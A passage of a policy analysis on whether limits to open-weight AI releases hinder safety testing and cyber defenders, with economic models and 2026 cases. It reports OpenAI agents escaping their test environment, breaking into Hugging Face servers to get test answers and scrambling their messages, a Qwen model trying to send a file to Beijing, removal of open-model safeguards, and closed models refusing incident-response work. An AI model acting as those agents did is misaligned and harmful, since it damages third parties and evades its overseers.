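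Another problem is how to train a model that is hard to tamper with. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step can include many examples. But an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted thousands of steps. Independent attacks are valuable because inventors have little incentive to look hard for flaws in their own defences.

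The argument for circularity has limits, though. Developers can test defences on their own unpublished models, as OpenAI did. Outsiders can keep using existing open models, and a defence that fails on a small model probably isn't worth trying on a large one. How well a model resists tampering by strangers also matters less if they can't get its weights. Withholding weights would most affect independent researchers testing whether a defence that works on today's open models will work on much stronger ones.

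A long ban on the strongest releases would be much worse for outside safety evaluators than a delay of a few weeks. A rule that required tests before release might even help them. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. If a model had to pass a tampering test before release, its developer would have a reason to pay for research on safeguards and to hire outside evaluators.

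### Permission to test

To a provider, an evaluator testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon looks much like someone who wants to make one. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so an evaluator who tries this in good faith can lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue or ban people who tested their systems responsibly.

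An evaluator who runs a downloaded model has no account for the developer to suspend, and the developer can't see the tests. But the licence may still prohibit some of them. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2, for example, forbids users from intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Read literally, that rule covers a researcher who removes them to find out how easily it can be done.

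Casper, Longpre and colleagues found in 2026 that many open developers wanted to support research and that some took part in programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. But some major open-weight developers still didn't consistently offer a safe harbour, and some hindered good-faith testing of their safeguards with legal terms or technical obstacles.

It is hard to know how many tests these terms prevent, because researchers rarely report the studies they decided not to do. The amount of published work on removing safeguards from open models suggests that many researchers aren't deterred. Those without a university or company lawyer to consult are probably the most cautious. Publishing the weights therefore removes the practical obstacles to testing more completely than the legal ones.

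### Deep access without publication

Supporters of limits can reply that evaluators don't need the weights to be public. Developers can give governments and contracted evaluators deep access while keeping the model private. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to do so.

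This could give evaluators more than a download does. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which a developer also shares details of the training data, internal test results and earlier versions of the model. People who download an open-weight model rarely get any of these. Embedded evaluators could also report a problem before release, when the developer can still fix it or withhold the model. Governments, too, can sometimes assess a model before its weights are published. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities said the weights had yet to be published.

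When deciding whether to release a particular model, this kind of access is clearly better than testing the weights after publication. Its main weakness is that the developer decides who gets it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access still depends on developers' discretion and often goes no further than prompting. Anyone the developer doesn't choose has to wait for the product, then test it through the same filters and usage limits as other customers. Those left out could include critics, little-known researchers and people in countries the developer distrusts.

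Developers also have practical reasons to keep the group small. Each additional evaluator takes up staff time and might leak company secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks with temporary accounts, records of what evaluators do and supervised work on company premises. Someone would still have to pay for these measures. A university group with a new idea and no track record is unlikely to be among the first evaluators admitted.

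Evaluators may have to sign non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can publish. There are good reasons to withhold some findings, such as details about a pathogen or an unpatched way around a safeguard, but the same agreements could cover findings that are merely embarrassing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming who did them. Evaluators may also have to rely on the company's statements about information they can't see. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

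A contract could protect an evaluator's right to publish methods and scores while keeping dangerous details private. It could also bar the developer from ending the evaluation over findings the developer disliked. Readers would then know more about the model, but they still couldn't run the tests themselves unless the developer gave them access too.

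## Do limits delay defenders more than attackers?

Safety evaluators test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Network defenders want models with that ability, because finding a flaw or decoding an intruder's software takes much the same skill whether the aim is attack or defense. Opponents of limits on release therefore argue that the limits delay defenders more than attackers. A foreign intelligence service that can't download a capable model may steal one or build its own, while a hospital's security team has to wait. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave these opponents an example.

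### What happened at Hugging Face

From July 9 to July 13, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. OpenAI (2026) found that the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then attacked Hugging Face's servers to get the test answers.

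Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the attack when its staff began to examine the logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it.

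The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which kept the credentials in the logs from reaching an outside company. They used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

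Much of the work was decoding the agents' messages, which the agents had compressed, scrambled with a key and split into pieces. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, according to a passage of its technical report included in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the decoded messages did, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on an IT company's blog. Hugging Face could have replaced every credential as a precaution, and it did begin a broad replacement, but without the decoding it would have known much less about what the intruder had taken.

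Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to tell the story this way. OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using its own open models for the investigation when the two companies first spoke, but the account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face alone. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that nobody has estimated how often the closed models refused, how long getting an exception would have taken, or how much difference GLM-5.2 made.

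Some American commentators concluded that closed models should refuse less. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Hugging Face itself said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers have got help from closed models by pretending to be defenders. A model that trusted everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would therefore help some attackers.

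The refusals came from safeguards on closed models, not from a limit on open release. Such a limit would have mattered by removing the fallback, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 13, less than four weeks before the attack began. If a rule had delayed that release by two months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as a closed model from November 2025 on short security tasks, but weaker in a long simulated attack. Nobody has tested whether it could have decoded the messages, so the delay could have added anything from almost no extra work to several days of it during the emergency.

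Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to switch, because it employs AI engineers and already had servers that could run a large model. A local council or a small charity would probably have had neither, and would have needed to find someone else to run the model during an emergency.

### A model of who has to wait

One incident can't show whether limits usually delay defenders more than attackers. Commey uses a mathematical model to work out what the answer depends on.

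In the model, a laboratory has already built an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and someone acting for society as a whole chooses how to release it. There are four options:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the system or approves each user.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the system early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
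- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately with very few safeguards.

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the system. Opportunistic attackers have little ability to find one, but some will misuse a capable system if it is cheap and easy to get. The defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteer programmers who protect their own networks and software.

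When access to a model is controlled, both sophisticated attackers and defenders need time to find a substitute. Attackers can steal the weights, train their own model on that model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or use a comparable model from another country. Defenders with little money often can't do these things, and many wouldn't break the law to do them.

Commey treats the time each group needs as random. Each group has a rate, λ (lambda), and waits 1/λ years on average. A group that has not yet succeeded has the same chance of success next month no matter how much time it has already spent. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year, for an average wait of about 1.05 years. Defenders have a rate of 0.70, for an average wait of about 1.43 years.

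After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is exp(−λt), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λt. Suppose that having the system gives a group an amount of capability q. Releasing the weights gives everyone that capability at once, but it adds nothing for a group that would have had a substitute by then anyway. The expected addition is therefore:

capability added by release = q × exp(−λt)

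After one year, release has added about 0.39q for sophisticated attackers (q × exp(−0.95)) and about 0.50q for defenders (q × exp(−0.70)). Opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute gain the full q, because their rate is zero. The table gives the same calculation for other dates.

| Time since release | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
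| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q | q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q | q |

In this example, withholding the weights harms defenders more than sophisticated attackers, as the opponents claim. This is true whenever attackers find substitutes faster and the system is equally useful to both. But the difference is modest, at about 0.11q after one year, which is close to its maximum with these rates.

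This result also depends on assuming that the system is equally useful to attackers and defenders. The paper drops that assumption in its full baseline, where the system is worth 1.10 to sophisticated attackers and 0.95 to defenders. With those values, release helps attackers more during the first seven months and defenders more after that. The same rates can therefore support either limits or release, depending on whether a government is worried about the next six months or the next two years.

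Different rates can reverse the result. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. After one year, release has added nearly four times as much for attackers as for defenders.

### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

A government deciding whether to allow a release has to weigh what each group does with the added capability. Suppose each unit prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when either group of attackers has it. After one year, release has added 0.50q for defenders and 1.39q for the two groups of attackers combined, so it does more harm than good. If opportunistic attackers were only a tenth as harmful per unit, the attackers' harm-weighted total would fall to about 0.49q, almost equal to the defenders' 0.50q. Sophisticated attackers find substitutes equally fast in both cases. The results differ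 only because of the assumed harm per unit from opportunistic attackers, who mostly don't look for substitutes.

The government also has to count irreversible losses, since nobody can recall published weights. Commey includes a one-time loss for this in both kinds of open release. The baseline sets it to zero for controlled access, although a hosted system can also cause lasting damage, for example if someone breaks into the provider. Other runs of the model vary that figure.

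Defenders can also be slow to use what they get. A patch protects a network only after someone has written, tested and installed it. If sophisticated attackers could use a published model immediately and defenders needed nine months, release would have added 0.62q for attackers after six months and nothing for defenders. Attackers also have work to do, such as choosing targets and avoiding detection. Commey varied both delays from zero to nine months. Immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only when defenders used the model sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

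Commey then combined all these factors into one welfare score for each policy, first with the baseline assumptions and then with 2,048 other combinations of 13 inputs. In the table, a score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
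| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some assumptions. Publishing with few restrictions is best when there is very little opportunistic misuse, because safeguards would prevent almost nothing. Safeguarded release is best at moderate levels of misuse, and giving defenders access first is best at higher levels. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

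Safeguards can be worth having even though skilled attackers will remove them. Under the baseline assumptions, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. GLM-5.2's safeguards may have affected defenders even less, since they rarely hindered AISI. But safeguards that rarely hinder users may not deter many attackers either.

The benefits of openness outside security affected the ranking at least as much as attackers' speed did. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of the combinations that gave lawful users the smallest benefits from open weights, and in 6.5% of those that gave them the largest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' speed to 12.9% in the fastest. A government that considered only who gets dangerous capabilities first would therefore miss much of what determines the best policy, including what researchers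 and small firms lose.

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range.

All the inputs, including the two rates, are also assumptions. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find an adequate substitute, how many people would misuse a model only because it was free to download, or how often providers block legitimate security work. The Hugging Face episode is a single case of blocked work. Providers could help measure one of the inputs by counting such refusals and recording how long customers waited for an exception. The rate for sophisticated attackers would be much harder to measure because they have strong reasons to hide what they have.

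### Can defenders use a head start?

A defender-first window resembles the way security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the company has time to fix it. In Commey's model, a window works if defenders are protected before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

The chance of success depends on how fast defenders work, how fast attackers find substitutes and how long the window lasts. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ (mu) and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance is:

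μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no deadline, and the second accounts for the deadline. In the paper's baseline, selected defenders have a rate of 2.5, so they take about five months on average to deploy protection. The table compares them with a slower group that takes two years on average. In both columns, attackers have the baseline rate of 0.95.

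| Length of window | Defenders who take 5 months on average | Defenders who take 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 7 months | 63% | 20% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| No end | 72% | 34% |

The first two rows match the lag that AISI measured between closed and open-weight models on security tasks. By this calculation, that lag would give many quick defenders enough time to protect themselves, but few slow ones. Extending the window from one year to forever hardly helps the quick group, because after a year most of them have either installed protection or been attacked first. Slow defenders would benefit more from help installing protection faster than from a longer wait.

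The baseline window in Commey's model lasts 1.72 years, but that figure isn't a recommendation. It is close to the calculation's two-year maximum and far longer than a testing requirement would normally delay a release.

Selected defenders may be quick to repair flaws because they are large, well-funded companies. A window does little for organisations they don't protect. The speed of repair also depends on someone sorting the flaws that AI finds. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of these flaws, checks them and passes them to defenders. According to Commey, the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

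### Did Claude Mythos stay ahead?

Anthropic tried something like the first stage of a defender-first window in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos model had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could combine several flaws into a working attack. Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. It did not promise to publish the weights later.

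R Street's *Model Panic*, a think-tank essay against restrictions on open models, argues that the barrier failed within weeks. It says that the security companies Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The Japanese developer Sakana AI reported that its system Fugu, which also coordinates several models, matched Mythos and Fable. R Street concludes that a company cannot restrict the capability by restricting a particular model.

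Low prices make this method plausible. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek would therefore cost as much as one with Opus. But repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the difficult step. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far in that attack as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model for such work.

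The comparison with Mythos would be more convincing if the two security companies had searched software that Mythos hadn't already examined. Once people know that a program contains a serious flaw, they have a reason to keep looking, and they may know roughly where to look. R Street doesn't report how many false alarms the open models raised, and a defender has to check each one. The claim about Fugu comes from the company that makes it.

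Government tests suggest that open models had not caught up with the leading closed models. AISI's estimate puts open models four to seven months behind, but it only includes closed models released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April and were among the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match them. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

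R Street also says that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models, but it doesn't name the test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier.

Part of the disagreement is about which capability counts. An older model might be an adequate substitute for Mythos at finding flaws in published code but a poor one at turning them into a working attack. Commey similarly argues that the time to a substitute has to refer to a particular task, so attackers and defenders each have several rates. The Vidoc and Aisle results, if they hold up, suggest a high rate for finding flaws. The government tests suggest a lower rate for exploiting them, though AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests and thinks it may have slightly underestimated their abilities. That combination would favour defenders for a while, since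 they need to find a flaw to repair it but don't always need to exploit it.

R Street's examples are also somewhat at odds with the claim that defenders wait while attackers don't. Vidoc and Aisle, both defenders, found a substitute within weeks, though they are specialists, so their speed is little evidence of how fast a hospital could do the same. According to R Street, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards within weeks of its release.

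Closed access caused a different kind of delay in June 2026. R Street reports that the US Commerce Department shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12 because of concerns about cyber risk, and that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Defenders who relied on them had to stop or use something else, while anyone with a downloaded model, whether a defender or an attacker, could keep using it.

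### One developer's decision or a rule for everyone

Commey's model concerns one laboratory that withholds one system while other developers can still publish theirs. R Street's examples also depend on that freedom, because Vidoc and Aisle used models that others had released. A rule covering every developer would remove that source of substitutes, and the rates would fall.

The effect on each group depends on its other options. In the model, a group's rate of obtaining a substitute is the sum of the rates for each of its routes to one. If other developers' open releases contributed 0.50 per year to each group's baseline rate, a figure chosen only for illustration, a worldwide rule stopping those releases would cut the rate from 0.95 to 0.45 for sophisticated attackers and from 0.70 to 0.20 for defenders. The average wait would rise from about 1 year to 2.2 years for sophisticated attackers,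 and from 1.4 years to 5 years for defenders.

On these numbers, a general rule would delay defenders much more than the most capable attackers. It would also do more to stop opportunistic attackers than one developer's restraint, because if only one developer holds back, those attackers just have to wait for the next comparable open release. A rule adopted by only one country would do much less to delay defenders or stop opportunistic attackers, because people elsewhere could still publish models that anyone can download.

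## Can limits that never ban release still shrink legitimate use?

A rule can reduce the number of open releases without forbidding any, by making publication cost slightly more than it brings in. Open releases are unusually sensitive to added costs because the publisher keeps only a small part of their value. Alibaba may gain cloud customers and a better reputation from Qwen, but it earns nothing from a laboratory that downloads the model and uses it for years. It therefore has no commercial reason to consider what that laboratory would lose when deciding whether to publish the next model.

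The seller of a closed model can also pass a new cost on to its customers. A publisher of free weights can't easily do this, since customers who dislike its hosting prices can run the same weights elsewhere. The publisher has to absorb the cost or stop publishing, and if it stops, users bear most of the loss.

### An invented release decision

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer expects to gain $2 million from publishing a model, mostly through hosting fees and new customers. A rule requires tests and paperwork that would cost $0.5 million. The developer's lawyers also see a 1% chance that someone will misuse the model and a court will order the developer to pay $100 million, which adds an expected cost of $1 million. The developer publishes because the expected gain of $2 million is more than the total expected cost of $1.5 million.

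Now suppose the rule adds a six-month review, and rivals release better models in the meantime. If the delay halves the model's value to the developer, publishing brings in $1 million but still costs $1.5 million. The developer then keeps the weights private, even though no official has blocked their release.

Withholding the model saves the developer $0.5 million. If users would have gained $50 million from it and the best substitute gives them 90% of that, they lose $5 million. The rule may still be a good one, because keeping the model private may also prevent harm, but the developer never compares that harm with the users' loss.

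More generally, if the model's value to the developer halves every six months, the developer publishes when:

B × 2^(−t/6) > C + q × L

B is the gain from immediate release, t is the delay in months, C is the compliance cost, q is the chance of a successful claim, and L is the size of that claim. With the figures above, the developer can tolerate a delay of about two and a half months. With no delay, it can tolerate a 1.5% chance of the claim but not a 2% chance.

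The table varies the size of the developer.

| Invented developer | Gain from release | Compliance cost | Expected liability | Net gain now | Net gain after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $10m in assets | $0.4m | $0.5m | $0.1m | −$0.2m | −$0.4m |
| Medium-sized developer | $2m | $0.5m | $1m | $0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Large company, $100m claim | $20m | $0.5m | $1m | $18.5m | $8.5m |
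| Large company, $2bn claim | $20m | $0.5m | $20m | −$0.5m | −$10.5m |

Compliance costs alone can stop a start-up, because they are the same for a developer of any size. Liability worries a start-up less, since a court can't collect more than the company has. A large company can easily afford to comply but has far more to lose in court. A government that wanted to protect small developers would therefore exempt them from fixed costs, as California does with the revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties. But that exemption wouldn't help if liability deterred large companies from releasing the models that small developers use.

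### How conditions reach users

The effect of a delay depends heavily on its length. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China's promised automatic licences for open releases have no established procedure yet, but that similar licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. In the invented example, a two-week wait would cost the developer about $0.1 million and wouldn't change its decision. But Colville also notes that the Chinese commerce ministry crippled the supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary export licences slowly. A trade dispute could likewise make the wait for an open release much longer than two weeks.

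Uncertain liability is harder to plan for, since lawyers can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance of a kind of lawsuit nobody has yet won. In the United States, lawsuits and state legislation are shaping the law on harm caused by AI, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers of AI systems liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university would probably qualify for the exemption, but a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers might not.

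A developer can sometimes avoid a condition by keeping its model below the threshold. Users lose very little if the developer trims a planned model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, but they lose more if the threshold stays fixed while closed models keep growing. A proposed threshold can also temporarily speed up releases. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft exempts technology that is already published, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule is final. A burst of releases just after a draft is therefore poor evidence that the rule will be harmless.

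Sites that host models can reduce legitimate use by removing models that developers are willing to publish. A host earns almost nothing from most models, since few people download them. Suppose a host earned $1 a year from a model and estimated a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $10 million claim over it. The expected cost would be $10 a year, so the host would remove the model. It would keep a popular model with the same risk, because that model would earn far more than $10 a year. The removals would mainly hurt people who depend on obscure versions, such as one fine-tuned for a language with few speakers.

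Rules can also stop people from using a published model by placing duties on whoever adapts it. A clinic that had to test a fine-tuned model as thoroughly as the original developer would probably give up and pay for an API. The EU has mostly avoided this problem because ordinary fine-tuning falls far below its threshold for such duties. However, its exemption for open-source developers shifts some work to the companies that build on their models. The developer doesn't have to supply technical information about an open model, so a company that needs it for its own product may have to get it by testing.

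Vague rules can lead to over-compliance, where people give up more than a rule requires because finding its exact limits is difficult or risky. Announcement 48 doesn't list open-weight release among the cases that require registration, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of a listed case. An open licence permits use abroad, so a cautious developer would register. This affects users very little if registration takes a few days.

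The vagueness could matter more for restricted or prohibited technology. Colville cites DeepInfer, DeepSeek software that helps models run more efficiently. The draft list includes methods for running models faster, and DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that was the most used on OpenRouter. Colville can't tell whether the software would need a licence. DeepSeek published it four days after the draft appeared, but a small developer without a trade lawyer might have waited.

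### A game-theoretic model of openness rules

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study a related decision. In their game, a "generalist" firm owns a general-purpose model and a "specialist" firm adapts it. A regulator first sets a threshold for how open a model must be to count as open source, and a penalty, p, that represents the cost of the duties less open models face. The firms bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses an openness level, ω (omega), from 0 for fully closed to 1 for fully open, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

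The generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

The generalist pays p only if the model's openness, ω, is below the threshold. The model's original performance is α₀, and its performance after the specialist's work is α₁, which also sets the revenue. The generalist receives a share δ (delta) of the revenue from a closed model. As the model becomes more open, the generalist gives up that revenue and gains a reputational benefit, ε (epsilon). Openness also raises the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely, α₀ω, but lowers the cost of running it, cα₁(1 − ω), because more users run the model themselves.

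Suppose a model has an original performance of 1, an even split of revenue, a reputational benefit of 0.1 and a running cost of 0.01. If the generalist keeps the model closed, it earns 0.49 minus the penalty. If the threshold is 0.2 and the generalist opens the model just enough to meet it, the specialist raises performance to about 1.06 and the generalist earns about 0.24. The generalist therefore opens the model only if the penalty exceeds about 0.25.

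If the threshold rises to 0.4, the generalist would make a small loss by meeting it, so it stays closed and pays the penalty instead. If the penalty exceeds 0.49, it withdraws the model altogether. This calculation holds the revenue split fixed, but in the paper the two firms renegotiate it under each rule.

Qiu and colleagues find that a badly chosen combination of threshold and penalty can hurt both the generalist that builds a model and the specialist that adapts it, without making the model any more open. A modest rule can benefit both firms when the model is weak, because the specialist can improve it a lot once it is open. When the model is strong, a rule can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist. Without regulation, the generalist increasingly prefers to keep its model closed as the model improves. This is consistent with companies such as Google, which publishes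 weaker models and sells access to stronger ones.

The paper models rules that reward openness, whereas a security condition makes openness more costly. If a condition added 0.1 to the cost of release in the first example, the generalist would open its model only if the penalty for staying closed exceeded about 0.35. The EU rewards openness with an open-source exemption, but the exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Companies therefore lose the legal reward for publishing their strongest models, which they already have the most commercial reason to keep closed.

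The game leaves out competing generalists and any harm from misuse, and it treats openness as a single number. Qiu and colleagues chose its cost functions and values for illustration. The game shows that a rule can backfire, but it doesn't show how often real rules do.

### The shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026

Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 18 days, starting on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use them, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

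The order allowed Americans to use the models, but they lost access too because the company couldn't separate them from the people the order targeted. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, add that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories. That figure overstates the share of staff the order covered, since many of these employees are US citizens or permanent residents, whom US export rules don't normally count as foreign persons.

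Both models were closed, so only part of this applies to open weights. A developer that publishes weights cannot check who downloads them from every site that hosts a copy. A rule limiting who could receive a model would therefore amount to a ban on publishing it, even if the rule allowed most people to have it.

The order also gave Anthropic almost no warning. A developer that knew about a condition months in advance could prepare the necessary checks before release. The shutdown is weak evidence about the effects of conditions such as testing or registration, which don't require a developer to sort its users.

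Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response to the order. No one can train such a model overnight, so at most the order influenced the release's timing or marketing. The order probably made open weights more attractive to foreign customers, who had just seen that a government could cut off a hosted model without notice.

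### What Chinese developers did after October 16

If China's draft had frightened Chinese developers, they might have published fewer models, waited longer to release weights, kept models under two trillion parameters or removed risky abilities. By early December 2026 there was some evidence that they had removed risky abilities, but little evidence of the other three changes.

| Model | Size | What the developer did |
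|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion parameters | Launched on October 23, published weights on November 4 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | Launched on November 16 without weights |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | 750 billion | Released in late November |
| GLM-5.5 (Z.ai) | About 3 trillion | Missed a planned November release |

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence against a chilling effect. The model is well over the draft's size threshold, and Moonshot had promised the weights when it launched the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are available on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy. Moonshot published them 12 days after launch, within the 10 to 14 days that RedMonk found typical of Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *China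 Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai took two weeks to publish GLM-5.3 in August, before registration began. Registration doesn't seem to have slowed Moonshot. But this was one release by a prominent company, made while the licence requirement was still a proposal.

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is harder to interpret. It came a month after the draft, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, notes that earlier Qwen flagships had open weights. Alibaba may have feared the coming rules, or it may have wanted to protect its revenue, since other hosts can't undercut its price of $4.50 per million output tokens without the model. It had already restricted commercial use of its open 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, which suggests it was worried about competing hosts.

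Moonshot dealt with the same commercial problem differently. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement.

Alibaba might also have had safety or reputational reasons. In October, the AI company Cohere said that another open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba plans to publish smaller versions of Qwen4 soon. That plan doesn't reveal Alibaba's motive, because a company would publish only the small models whether it wanted to avoid the two-trillion-parameter threshold or protect its most profitable product.

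### Did the draft make open models worse at cyber defence?

Several Chinese developers reduced their models' offensive computer security abilities in the autumn. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It reports that the published model solved 81% of the problems on one difficult test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, so the failure rate doubled. A security team that downloads the model to investigate an attack may also find it less capable, even though Moonshot released the weights on time.

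Ding and Anderson report that Tencent also cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. They connect these changes to the draft's proposed ban on attack tools but quote no developer who gives the ban as a reason. A direct link is doubtful for Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared and had probably chosen the training data well before that.

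Moonshot could have known the revisions were coming. They had been in preparation since the first half of the year, and officials had consulted companies, according to the state-media post described in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Developers also had reasons for caution unrelated to the draft. In October, CrowdStrike researchers said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said publicly that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

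The damage to lawful users depends on what a developer removes. Alibaba said that for Qwen4-Max, it kept training data for finding and repairing software flaws and removed data meant to improve attack skills. If that separation works, defenders lose little. But it may not work well, because the two skills overlap so much. Outsiders can't check because they don't have access to the model's weights.

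### Delays with other causes

Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, missed its November date, and the company instead released GLM-5.4, which is far below China's proposed threshold of two trillion. Although this looks like an attempt to avoid the rule, people familiar with the matter gave other reasons in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times. One said that GLM-5.5 had been held up because American companies had become better at stopping Chinese developers from training on their models' answers. New US limits on overseas computing could delay it into 2027. Z.ai's plan for a three-trillion-parameter model is also hard to reconcile with an effort to stay under the threshold, though it may have made the plan before it saw the draft rule.

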